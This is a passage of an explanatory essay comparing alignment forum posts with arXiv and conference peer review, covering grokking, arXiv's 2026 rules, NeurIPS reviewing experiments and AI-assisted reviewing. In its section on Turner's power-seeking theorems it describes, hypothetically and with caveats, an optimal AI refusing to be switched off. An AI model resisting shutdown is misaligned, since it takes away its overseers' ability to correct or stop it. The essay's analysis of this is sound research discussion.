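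The 300-hour rule is rough. Manheim estimates that Garrabrant's post took far less than that to write, although much more thinking and discussion came before it. Turning it into a paper took about another hundred hours. Rice's paper also seems to have needed fewer than 300 hours, unless one counts work on the earlier project.

### The grokking post

The LessWrong team nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs, then shelved it. Neel Nanda's experience suggests that the tool might not have been enough to turn a post into a preprint.

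In August 2022 Nanda published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) on the Alignment Forum. In grokking, a small neural network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time, then quite suddenly learns to solve those too. He wanted to know what changes inside the network.

His main example was a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. He found that it places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, and adds them by combining their angles. It gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *a* and *b* are the numbers being added and the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

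One frequency does not separate the candidates clearly. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore combines five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 only about 1.4.

Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content it does not accept. He was also paying someone about $200 to convert the text to LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine learning researchers use. arXiv rejected the LaTeX version too, without giving a reason. Another participant in the discussion had heard that Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, liked the content of the analysis, and blamed the formatting. Formatting would explain the first rejection better than the second, since the second version was in LaTeX. Nanda gave up for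 the time being and took the episode as evidence against the idea that putting posts on arXiv was easy.

A much revised version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), appeared on arXiv on 12 January 2023. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it and listed it among the top 25 per cent of papers.

| | Post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
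| Authors | Nanda and Lieberum | Nanda, Chan, Lieberum, Smith and Steinhardt |
| Central claim | Grokking is closely related to sudden improvements seen in many kinds of training | Measurements based on the network's algorithm reveal gradual progress before the sudden improvement |
| Main network | Five frequencies, explaining 95% of the variation in its outputs | The same result |
| Other networks | Several, but not an exhaustive check | Tests with other random starting points, designs and divisors |
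| Speculation | In the main text, with notes on the author's confidence | Partly moved to an appendix |

The central result was therefore already in the post. The tests on other networks were an important addition because a finding about one network may be an accident of its random starting values. Lawrence Chan did much of this work and added another measure of how much the network had come to rely on a few frequencies.

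The paper's title refers to quantities that change steadily while the network still does badly on new examples. Two of them are versions of the network's loss, a measure of its error. Nanda and colleagues calculate restricted loss by removing every frequency except the five important ones, and excluded loss by removing those five and testing the network on its training data. If the network has only memorised the examples, removing the five should do little harm. The harm grows as the network comes to rely on the general method.

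They use these measures to divide training into three phases. The network memorises for about 1,400 passes through the data, then builds the general method until about pass 9,400. In the last phase it discards what it memorised, and only then does it suddenly succeed on new examples. The post had already used excluded loss and described separate stages of training, but the paper made the measurements its main subject.

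The post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, covers some things that the paper treats more briefly or leaves to an appendix. In the post, Nanda speculated that large models may learn most of their abilities in sudden steps, which look like smooth progress when there are enough of them. He warned that this part "could easily be totally wrong". The paper is the better source to cite for the result, but the post shows more clearly what Nanda suspected and how sure he was.

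Readers of the post also did some checking. One argued that the sudden improvement was an artefact of AdamW, the method used to adjust the network's weights, and gave an example with 101 weights. The same reader withdrew the argument in January 2023 after noticing that it relied on an unstated and mostly false assumption about how AdamW treats different weights.

In a later review of his own work, Nanda wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer. He gave most of the credit to Chan, who did almost all the work of preparing the submission, so it is hard to tell how much the referees contributed. Nanda found academic conventions tedious. He guessed that academic publication accounted for less than half of the work's effect in drawing people into interpretability, and thought its popularity on Twitter had done much more to make people aware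 of it.

### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv states plainly that its moderation is not peer review. The moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They check whether a submission looks like a research article, belongs in its chosen category and would interest researchers there, but they give authors no feedback on the work.

The written rules also let them decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, though in practice moderation may be less like refereeing than this suggests. In *Moderating principles* (2022), the moderator of arXiv's section on computation and language describes "essentially no quality control". This moderator accepts papers that ask and answer a specific question, systematically survey other work, or present an openly available dataset. An answer need not be new, interesting or even correct, since judging that is a reviewer's job.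 Other moderators may be stricter.

Manheim gave his own paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" as an example. He later considered it poorly researched, and he had not realised that other people's work had already superseded it, but arXiv's moderators had let it through.

A paper's presence on arXiv therefore shows that a specialist found its form and subject acceptable, not that anyone followed the proofs, reran the experiments or searched for earlier work. Readers may give it more credit than that. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that in computer science, a complete paper on arXiv can confer status by itself.

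arXiv is a better archive than the forums. Authors can replace a paper with a new version, but the old one remains available, and they cannot normally have a paper removed after arXiv has announced it. arXiv has also arranged for two outside services to preserve its content. A LessWrong author, by contrast, can move a post back to drafts.

arXiv also has a formal way to publish criticism. According to *Policies for specific content types*, a critic can submit a short comment on a paper if the comment's title or description identifies that paper. The paper's authors may reply. With rare exceptions, arXiv accepts such comments only on work it already hosts, so a critic of a forum post will usually have to write a complete paper to publish the criticism on arXiv.

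### The rules in 2026

Since 2022, arXiv has received far more papers, including many that people wrote with language models. Submissions passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education. These are the rules most likely to affect someone converting a post:

- **Endorsement.** A first-time author in a subject needs the support of an established arXiv author in that field. Until 21 January 2026, an email address from a recognised institution was usually enough.
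- **Surveys and position papers.** Since 31 October 2025, authors in computer science have had to show that a journal or conference has accepted such a paper after peer review.
- **Unchecked AI output.** Authors who leave clear evidence of it in a paper risk a one-year ban.
- **Number of papers.** An author may submit two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions.

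An endorser must know the author or see the paper, but does not have to read it closely or check that it is correct. Endorsement does not guarantee acceptance. The change in January mainly affects newcomers at universities, since independent researchers without an institutional address already needed an endorser.

Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's computing section, announced the ban in May 2026. 404 Media, a technology news site, printed his examples of clear evidence, which include references to papers that do not exist and a language model's remarks to the author, such as an offer to make changes. He defended the penalty by arguing that if authors have not checked what a model wrote, readers cannot trust anything in the paper. The Next Web reported that a section chair must confirm each ban and that authors can appeal.

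Dietterich also said that after the one-year ban, authors would need to have papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before submitting them to arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026), a physics magazine. He said that arXiv would require prior acceptance in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and would typically lift the requirement after three accepted papers. He also said that arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible.

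Richardson doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule consistently. He cited a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they punished only a few offenders, others would have little reason to stop. A preprint may contain invented references even if its authors have not been banned.

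Language models can now do much of the formatting that Nanda paid for in 2022, and Singh (2025) argues that looking scholarly means less now that models can produce that look. But an author who asks a model to add citations to a post must check every one, because a single invented reference could lead to a ban for everyone named on the paper. LessWrong requires authors to mark what a model wrote, while arXiv requires them to report significant use of such tools and take responsibility for the result.

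### Fewer places for arguments and research agendas

The rule on surveys and position papers matters most for conceptual posts. A position paper argues for a point of view about a field, as many of the best-known alignment posts do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, for example, argues that researchers should change what they work on. An arXiv moderator could reasonably classify a paper version as a position paper and ask for evidence of peer review. arXiv accepted Rice's paper on agent foundations before the rule changed, but might now ask for the same evidence.

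arXiv's defence is that its volunteers could no longer cope. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and according to 404 Media, it described many as little more than annotated bibliographies. Position papers and surveys had never officially been among the types of content it accepted, but moderators had let in some at their discretion. The Decoder, a website that covers AI, reported that these papers had once been rare and of high quality. Research papers on the social effects of technology are exempt from the new requirement.

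The rule disadvantages people without much money or institutional support. A student or independent researcher who can't afford to run an experiment can often still write a position paper, because an argument needs no computing budget. An argument about current AI systems may also go out of date during the months it takes to get a conference decision. Adding a theorem or an experiment could turn the work into an ordinary research paper, but it might not improve the argument.

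Research agendas were hard to get onto arXiv even before 2025. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces and proposals for future research among the submissions arXiv typically refuses. The moderator who wrote *Moderating principles* usually rejected short proposals without results, even promising ones that a workshop had published, but might accept one worked out in useful detail. A post such as Demski's *Learning Normativity*, which proposes an approach and sketches a possible solution, would be a doubtful case by these standards.

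*Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers* (2023) proposed that conferences review position papers in a separate track and judge them on whether they are carefully reasoned and supported by citations. A paper accepted in such a track would meet arXiv's peer-review requirement.

An author can also use another repository. arXiv rejected a PDF of *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a long series of LessWrong posts, without saying why. The author suspected the informal tone, the layout or the unusual mixture of disciplines, and put the PDF on OSF, a general research repository, instead. Zenodo accepts work from any field. For papers that fall under arXiv's new rule, the Stanford Digital Repository offers Stanford researchers a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easier to cite. These repositories help more with citation than with finding readers, since fewer machine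 learning researchers look there for new work.

### Laboratories' own research sites

Researchers at a large AI company may not need arXiv or a forum to publish their work. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes long, illustrated articles on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. One of these, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), presented methods for working out what the parts of a language model do. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their paper, which passed peer review at ICLR, drew heavily on these self-published methods.

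A laboratory can publish on its own site as soon as it is ready, with interactive figures and as much detail as it likes. No outside moderator can reject an article for looking like a blog post. Colleagues may have reviewed the work thoroughly, but readers depend on the laboratory to tell them so. The laboratory also chooses which results to release and may have a commercial interest in how its models appear.

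Few researchers can publish this way, because they need a laboratory willing to host their work. Work published this way also usually lacks the forums' open comment threads, so critics have to respond elsewhere, where readers may not find their criticism. Laboratory staff can avoid that problem by posting on a forum, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

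## How forum review compares with conference review

An author who has turned a post into a paper can also submit it to a conference, as Nanda and his co-authors did with their work on grokking. A forum post may or may not get a close reading, and arXiv's moderators do not try to read papers closely. A conference assigns several reviewers to each paper and requires them to write reviews, but they often disagree and do not have to check every line of a proof.

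### How a large conference reviews a paper

NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions in 2025, or about 25 per cent. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) also reports 21,921 technical reviewers. If each paper received three reviews, each reviewer would have reviewed about three papers on average.

The handbook that NeurIPS (2026) wrote for authors and reviewers sets out the procedure:

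1. Authors submit an anonymous paper with up to nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices.
2. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read. Software then assigns papers using these bids, the reviewers' own publications and their workloads.
3. Each reviewer writes a report, scores the paper from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score from 1 to 6.
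4. An area chair, who supervises the reviewers of a group of papers, tells the authors which problems matter most for the decision.
5. The authors reply to each report in up to 10,000 characters. They may describe new results but may not revise the paper.
6. The authors, reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, after which the reviewers and area chair continue in private.
7. The area chair recommends a decision, and more senior chairs check that different area chairs are applying similar standards.

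The fourth step was new in 2026. NeurIPS introduced it as a pilot, which it described in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026).

In the NeurIPS (2026) timetable, reviewing began on 29 May. Authors saw their reviews on 22 July, had until 27 July to write a first reply, and learned the decision on 24 September, almost 17 weeks after reviewing began.

A reviewer can do all this without checking everything in the paper. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of theoretical papers to examine the core arguments until they are highly confident in the results, but does not expect them to verify every line. Reviewers need not read supplementary material, where authors put their code. They also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 can mean that they did not check the mathematics carefully. Conference reviewers might also have missed the faulty step in *Circuits in Superposition*.

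### What each system offers an author

| | The two forums | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Comments can arrive within minutes, but a serious objection may take months | Almost 17 weeks from the start of reviewing to a decision in 2026 |
| Guaranteed reading | None | Several reviewers and an area chair |
| Expertise in alignment | Many readers know the field, but fewer may know the technical methods | Reviewers often know the methods, but may not know the field |
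| Anonymity | Authors and critics use real names or stable pseudonyms | Authors and reviewers do not know who the others are |
| Incentives to review | Interest in the subject, karma and reputation | A duty to the conference, with penalties for neglecting it |
| Public record | The comment thread, except for anything the author or moderators delete | Reviews and discussion of accepted papers, and of rejected ones if the authors agree |
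| Later correction | Authors can edit the post or add a notice at any time | Authors can make minor changes for a short time after the conference |

The conference's main advantage is that it guarantees a paper will be read, which matters particularly for work that few forum users would choose to read. But the quality of the reviews varies. The organisers acknowledged in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that many authors had received late or poor reviews. Under the 2026 rules, reviewers who are also authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they have finished reviewing other people's, or until two days before the authors' reply period ends. The chairs can reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers.

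Some researchers doubt that even a conscientious referee helps much. One forum user with several physics publications recalled that the only useful thing a referee had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation. The user later became more hopeful about peer review, partly because they would work harder on a review if someone personally asked them for it than they would on a public post.

Alignment researchers who submit to a conference may also get reviewers who do not see why their question matters. NeurIPS tells area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", and asks them to correct for this. Several conference reviewers will at least read a proof on an unfashionable subject, though they may mark it down for significance.

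Anonymity protects less-known authors from being judged by their reputation, which Raemon worried about in the LessWrong Review. This protection is weaker when the work has already appeared on a forum, because a reviewer may recognise it. NeurIPS still accepts papers that are already public under their authors' names, including on personal websites and social media, but it forbids reviewers from trying to find out who the authors are. An author can therefore publish a post first and submit the paper later, though advertising the work aggressively during review may break the rules.

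Conferences review arguments as well as experiments and theorems. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes a separate track for position papers, which could be a venue for the kind of argument that arXiv now accepts only after peer review.

### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. The 2021 organisers did the same with a much larger number of papers, and did not tell the committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results:

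| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had repeated the process with other reviewers. The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of the papers overall, because most papers are rejected and they agreed on most of the rejections. The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6 per cent.

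Being more selective would not have made NeurIPS reviewing more consistent. The conference picks a few accepted papers for talks or other special attention. Of the papers that two committees reviewed separately in 2021, one committee picked 29 and the other picked 25, and they agreed on only three.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. After adjusting for some reviewers giving higher scores overall, they found that about half the remaining variation in scores reflected a quality that reviewers agreed on, and the other half reflected individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. They did not want to remove all opinion, because committees could make consistent but wrong decisions if, for example, they all rejected papers with short reference lists.

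They also counted the papers' citations. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores did not significantly correlate with citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising the best ones. Citations are a crude measure of importance and weak evidence of correctness.

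In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and their supervisors why the committees had disagreed. In 48 per cent of the answers, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In others, the committees valued the contribution differently. More worryingly, in some, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. One committee had accepted four papers that the organisers then rejected for what they considered fatal flaws. The reviewers who missed those flaws had agreed to read the papers and had weeks to do so.

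The committees in the 2021 experiment may have disagreed more than they otherwise would have because some authors, knowing that two committees were reading their paper, answered only the one that seemed more likely to accept it. In 50 cases, authors left comments only on the copy with the higher average score.

One rejection from NeurIPS is weak evidence that a paper is bad. Acceptance is reasonable evidence that a paper is not obviously poor, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a rejected one or that its proofs are right.

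### AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI, another large AI conference, has tried using a language model as an extra reviewer. During reviewing for its 2026 meeting, from August to November 2025, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommended decision. The organisers report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) that producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered.

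The model read each paper in five stages, looking for problems with its overall story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

The organisers invited authors, reviewers and chairs to rate AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews. Respondents rated AI reviews higher on six of nine measures. The largest difference, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.67 points for identifying technical errors. AI reviews also scored higher for raising points the respondent had not considered (by 0.61) and for thoroughness (by 0.48). On the other three measures, respondents thought AI reviews more often exaggerated minor issues, made technical errors and gave unhelpful advice.

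People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from a model, so these ratings may not be typical. The ratings also measure what respondents thought of the reviews, not how many real errors the reviews found. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

46.6 per cent of the reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find. But 49.4 per cent agreed that it had overlooked something a person would probably have noticed. Only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty, significance and impact. Other complaints were that the reviews were too long, misread equations or tables, or showed no understanding of a particular field's standards.

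Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers into which a model had inserted errors. The system found 500 of the 783 errors, while a model simply asked to review the paper found 336. The system found 76 per cent of the errors in correctness but only 45 per cent of those about significance. Another model judged whether each review had found the error, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than an author's own.

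A different trial, at ICLR in 2025, used AI to help reviewers improve their reviews. The Alignment journal, a new venue that plans to offer its own reviewers AI reports, describes the results on its blog. Software sent private suggestions to the writers of randomly selected reviews, and 27 per cent of recipients revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was the revised one preferred it 89 per cent of the time.

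These tools could be more useful on the forums than at a conference, where every paper already has human reviewers. An author could run a similar check for very little money before publishing, and it might catch a wrong sign or a missing control experiment. But it would be a poor substitute for a specialist. *Solar storms* contained serious mistakes that several AI fact-checkers had failed to prevent. Models have improved considerably since AAAI ran its trial, so the trial's figures probably understate what a current system would find.

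### How far alignment researchers agree

The NeurIPS experiments covered machine learning as a whole. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement on alignment and other AI safety research. They wanted to know whether language models could judge research proposals, and needed human judgements for comparison.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and asked them to score 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher in one pair preferred the same proposal as a researcher in the other pair.

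Before discussion, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49 per cent. It rose clearly, to 68 per cent, only when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. A stricter method, which counts only cases where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the pairs. The team had selected these pairs for being clear, so two experienced researchers may agree much less often on an ordinary pair.

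The team analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17 per cent, one person had misread the proposal, as Shimi's team had misread Kokotajlo, and in 9 per cent, someone didn't know about earlier work.

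A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The judges, who were researchers, had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, about six minutes each. Conference reviewers have more time, and finished papers contain results as well as plans, so reviewers might agree more about papers than the judges did about proposals. However, many forum voters probably spend no more than six minutes on a post before judging it.

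This is a reason to be careful with any single referee's, moderator's or popular commenter's verdict on whether alignment work matters. Language models do not yet solve the problem. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs.

### The power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, presented one of the best-known theoretical results in alignment in forum posts and at NeurIPS 2021. The result concerns an old worry that AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain power, because power is useful for almost anything.

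Suppose an AI can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Its reward depends only on the final outcome, and each of the four outcomes has a different reward. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, the highest one belongs to an outcome the AI can reach only by staying on. An AI that always gets the highest possible reward will therefore stay on in three-quarters of cases, although nobody gave it a desire to survive.

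*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and his co-authors, generalises this counting argument to a class of Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The theorems give conditions under which, for most reward functions (ways of assigning rewards to states), optimal policies keep options open.

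The paper defines a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible outcome can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4. But the theorems do not imply that the more powerful option is always more likely to be optimal, and an appendix gives a counterexample in which an action leading to a state with power 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than one leading to a state with power 2/3.

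Two large gaps separate the theorems from a real AI system. Developers do not pick reward functions at random, so a result that holds for most reward functions may not hold for the ones they use. Training also may not produce an optimal policy, or even a system that tries to get reward.

Turner's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), addresses part of the second gap. It replaces optimal policies with any decision-making process that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its settings, such as its goal. If most outcomes require power, most settings will lead to power-seeking. His *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, but only to those that optimise the reward function used to train them.

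Turner himself came to doubt that condition. Later in 2022 he argued on LessWrong that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, does not generally produce a system whose goal is to get reward. He has since criticised people for citing the theorems as evidence that trained AI systems will seek power.

His criticism does not invalidate the proofs, which are mainly what conference reviewers have to assess in a theoretical paper. Under the current NeurIPS guidelines, mathematical correctness is the main test of quality for such papers, and experiments are not required. Reviewers are also asked to judge whether the assumptions are appropriate, but partly by the standards of earlier theoretical work. A theorem about optimal policies can meet these criteria without applying to any system a company has trained.

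LessWrong's users could consider the wider question when Turner rewrote his original post for the yearly Review, and he could publish his later doubts on the same site. The conference paper is harder to update, so anyone who cites it for a claim about real AI systems should also read what Turner has written since.

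## Forum research and the academic literature

Conference reviewers have to score a paper's originality, so they must at least consider earlier work, though they sometimes miss closely related papers, as the 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed. No one on the forums is assigned to check for earlier work. Moderators look briefly at a newcomer's first post, but otherwise the check depends on the author and any readers who happen to know the subject. Several critics think these authors and readers often don't know the academic literature well enough.

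### How much alignment research is on the forums

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. It used software to sort the texts into five groups by similarity of content, without labelling the subjects beforehand. The field was growing quickly, and several subfields were developing in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv.

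There were about three posts for every paper, but this ratio is a poor guide to where most of the research was, because many posts are much shorter and less finished than a paper. The split between theory and applied work is more useful for checking novelty, because academics who followed only arXiv would have missed much of the theory, so they were unlikely to point out that a theoretical post repeated something they knew.

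In a survey by Thibodeau and colleagues the same year, about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research, according to *Unintentional AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post about searching ordinary AI research for results useful to safety. The post also reports that 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019 alone, which gives an idea of how much research there is to search.

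Kirchner and colleagues did not count how often posts and papers cite each other, and no later study seems to have done so. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found fragile connections between AI safety and AI ethics research, but both of those groups write papers. Nobody knows what share of forum posts repeats academic work, so the critics must rely on experience and examples.

### Would a referee have noticed?

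David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities should write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* lists the reasons they gave him for not doing so: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Krueger thought they were missing out on contact with experts they had never met. He added, cynically by his own account, that staying out of academic venues also protects researchers from more skilled competitors who might make their work obsolete. One reader thought it much more likely that people found academic writing boring and exaggerated its drawbacks.

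David Manheim, who had helped turn two forum projects into preprints, agreed with Krueger. He wrote that forum authors can easily believe they are making progress when referees would have "quickly demolished" their work for duplicating something they had not heard of or for being otherwise badly thought out. He did not say how often this happens, but he writes for both forums and reviewed venues, and found that he had to think more clearly for the reviewed ones.

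A researcher who writes about neuroscience and alignment said that posts take far less time than papers, and that getting some projects into a conference could cut the amount of research done by half or more. The researcher had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but regularly emailed neuroscientists with questions and asked them to comment on drafts that discussed their work. Some of them remarked that probably nobody except their collaborators and referees had ever read their papers so closely. The researcher also doubted that people with no background in a technical subject could easily follow its most important work, which is a reason to expect little from an outside referee.

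Manheim replied that the researcher was unusually proactive and that most forum authors did not do this. The exchange suggests that an author can get expert advice without a journal if they ask for it.

In June 2023, the philosopher David Thorstad objected more broadly to the effective altruism movement's reliance on blog and forum posts. He argued that journal referees, unlike forum commenters, are specialists, can be frank because they are anonymous, and can get a weak paper rejected. He also thought that scholars who looked at these posts often stopped reading because they quickly spotted false or confused claims about their own fields.

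As evidence that referees are useful, he cited Card and DellaVigna, who found that among papers submitted to four leading economics journals, those that referees recommended more strongly were later cited more. This suggests that referees, at least in economics, can recognise work other people will use. It does not show how often referees catch duplication of earlier work, or how often forum authors duplicate it.

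One researcher replied on the EA Forum that the preprint of their paper had 97 citations and the peer-reviewed version had 7, and that they could remember only one person objecting to the lack of peer review. They had also compared the referees' comments with the discussion on LessWrong, and thought each was better in some ways. The criticism that turned out to be strongest, that a trend in the paper was growing faster than exponentially, came only from LessWrong and Twitter. This example favors the forum for checking correctness, but a referee who has spent years with the relevant literature still has an obvious advantage in judging novelty.

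### Old problems under new names

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, gave specific examples of what he saw as the AI safety community repeating and renaming other people's work in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, part of a 2023 series of posts. He had often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start projects rather than read much, and he thought this advice had led to the repetition and renaming. In a survey of interpretability that he had helped write, only 4 of the 21 subsections consisted largely of work from the safety community.

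His longest example concerns superposition, the idea behind *Circuits in Superposition*. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and in 2020 they called such neurons "polysemantic" and used the word "superposition". But Casper traced similar ideas much further back:

- In 1989 Thorpe studied how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, under the name "distributed coding".
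- In 2012 Bengio and colleagues described representations as "entangled" when different neurons mix them together. Many papers on disentangling them followed.
- In 2016 Arora and colleagues wrote about "polysemous" words, whose different meanings lie in superposition within the list of numbers that represents the word.

Casper concluded that two groups had been working on the same problems under different names. For example, in 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed making neurons in the same layer compete, so that each would respond to fewer unrelated things. Competition between neurons was already a familiar remedy, and AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network from 2012, had used a form of it. Casper thought Elhage and colleagues discussed this history so little that their technique seemed more original than it was.

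He also qualified the charge, noting that Olah and colleagues seemed to have known about the work on entanglement and that a later paper from the same circle discussed earlier research much more thoroughly. The works he criticised were written by researchers at AI companies and were not forum posts, so the example is better evidence about the reading habits of a community that uses the forums than about the effect of publishing on one.

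One commenter thought that reinventing an idea could be valuable and strongly downvoted the post for ignoring this. Another objected to Casper's comparison between reverse-engineering a network and program synthesis, in which software writes programs automatically. This commenter thought the similarity might be a good reason to read about program synthesis, but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word.

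A dispute about finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical approach to reasoning about causes, shows why the charge should be made carefully. A commenter had linked to an academic survey, and another reader took this to mean that academics had already done what Garrabrant did. The reader skimmed the survey, found nothing like Garrabrant's work, and asked for a page number. The commenter agreed that Garrabrant's framework was different, but said many academics were already asking the question behind it, which was how to study causes before anyone has decided what the variables are. The commenter had seen no post on finite factored sets that mentioned this academic work, and thought people who had not read it were unlikely to improve on it.

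Garrabrant's framework could therefore be new even though the question was not. Someone checking whether a post is original should consider the question, the method and the result separately, because the post may be original in only one of them. An author who doesn't know the earlier attempts also can't tell readers why their own is better.

### Two groups studying language models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how interpretability research on language models came to have two separate communities. Academics in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing such work by 2016, and in 2018 they started a workshop on it, BlackboxNLP. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image-recognition networks, where the approach was new. When he and others moved to language models the following year, they entered a field that already had similar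 aims and methods.

Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in private chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed academic publication because they feared it would help others build dangerous AI. To NLP researchers, these newcomers seemed to be ignoring their papers, while the newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers were not interested. Many NLP researchers did not know the mechanistic interpretability community existed.

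Saphra and Wiegreffe give activation patching as an example of misplaced credit. In this technique, researchers replace part of a network's internal activity with activity recorded from a different input, then see how the output changes. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In 2023 the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov complained that another paper had not addressed about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines for comparison.

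Missing this work can lead to mistakes as well as unfair credit. NLP researchers had long used probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a larger model's internal activity. They found that in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so someone relying on them could miss this warning and repeat the error.

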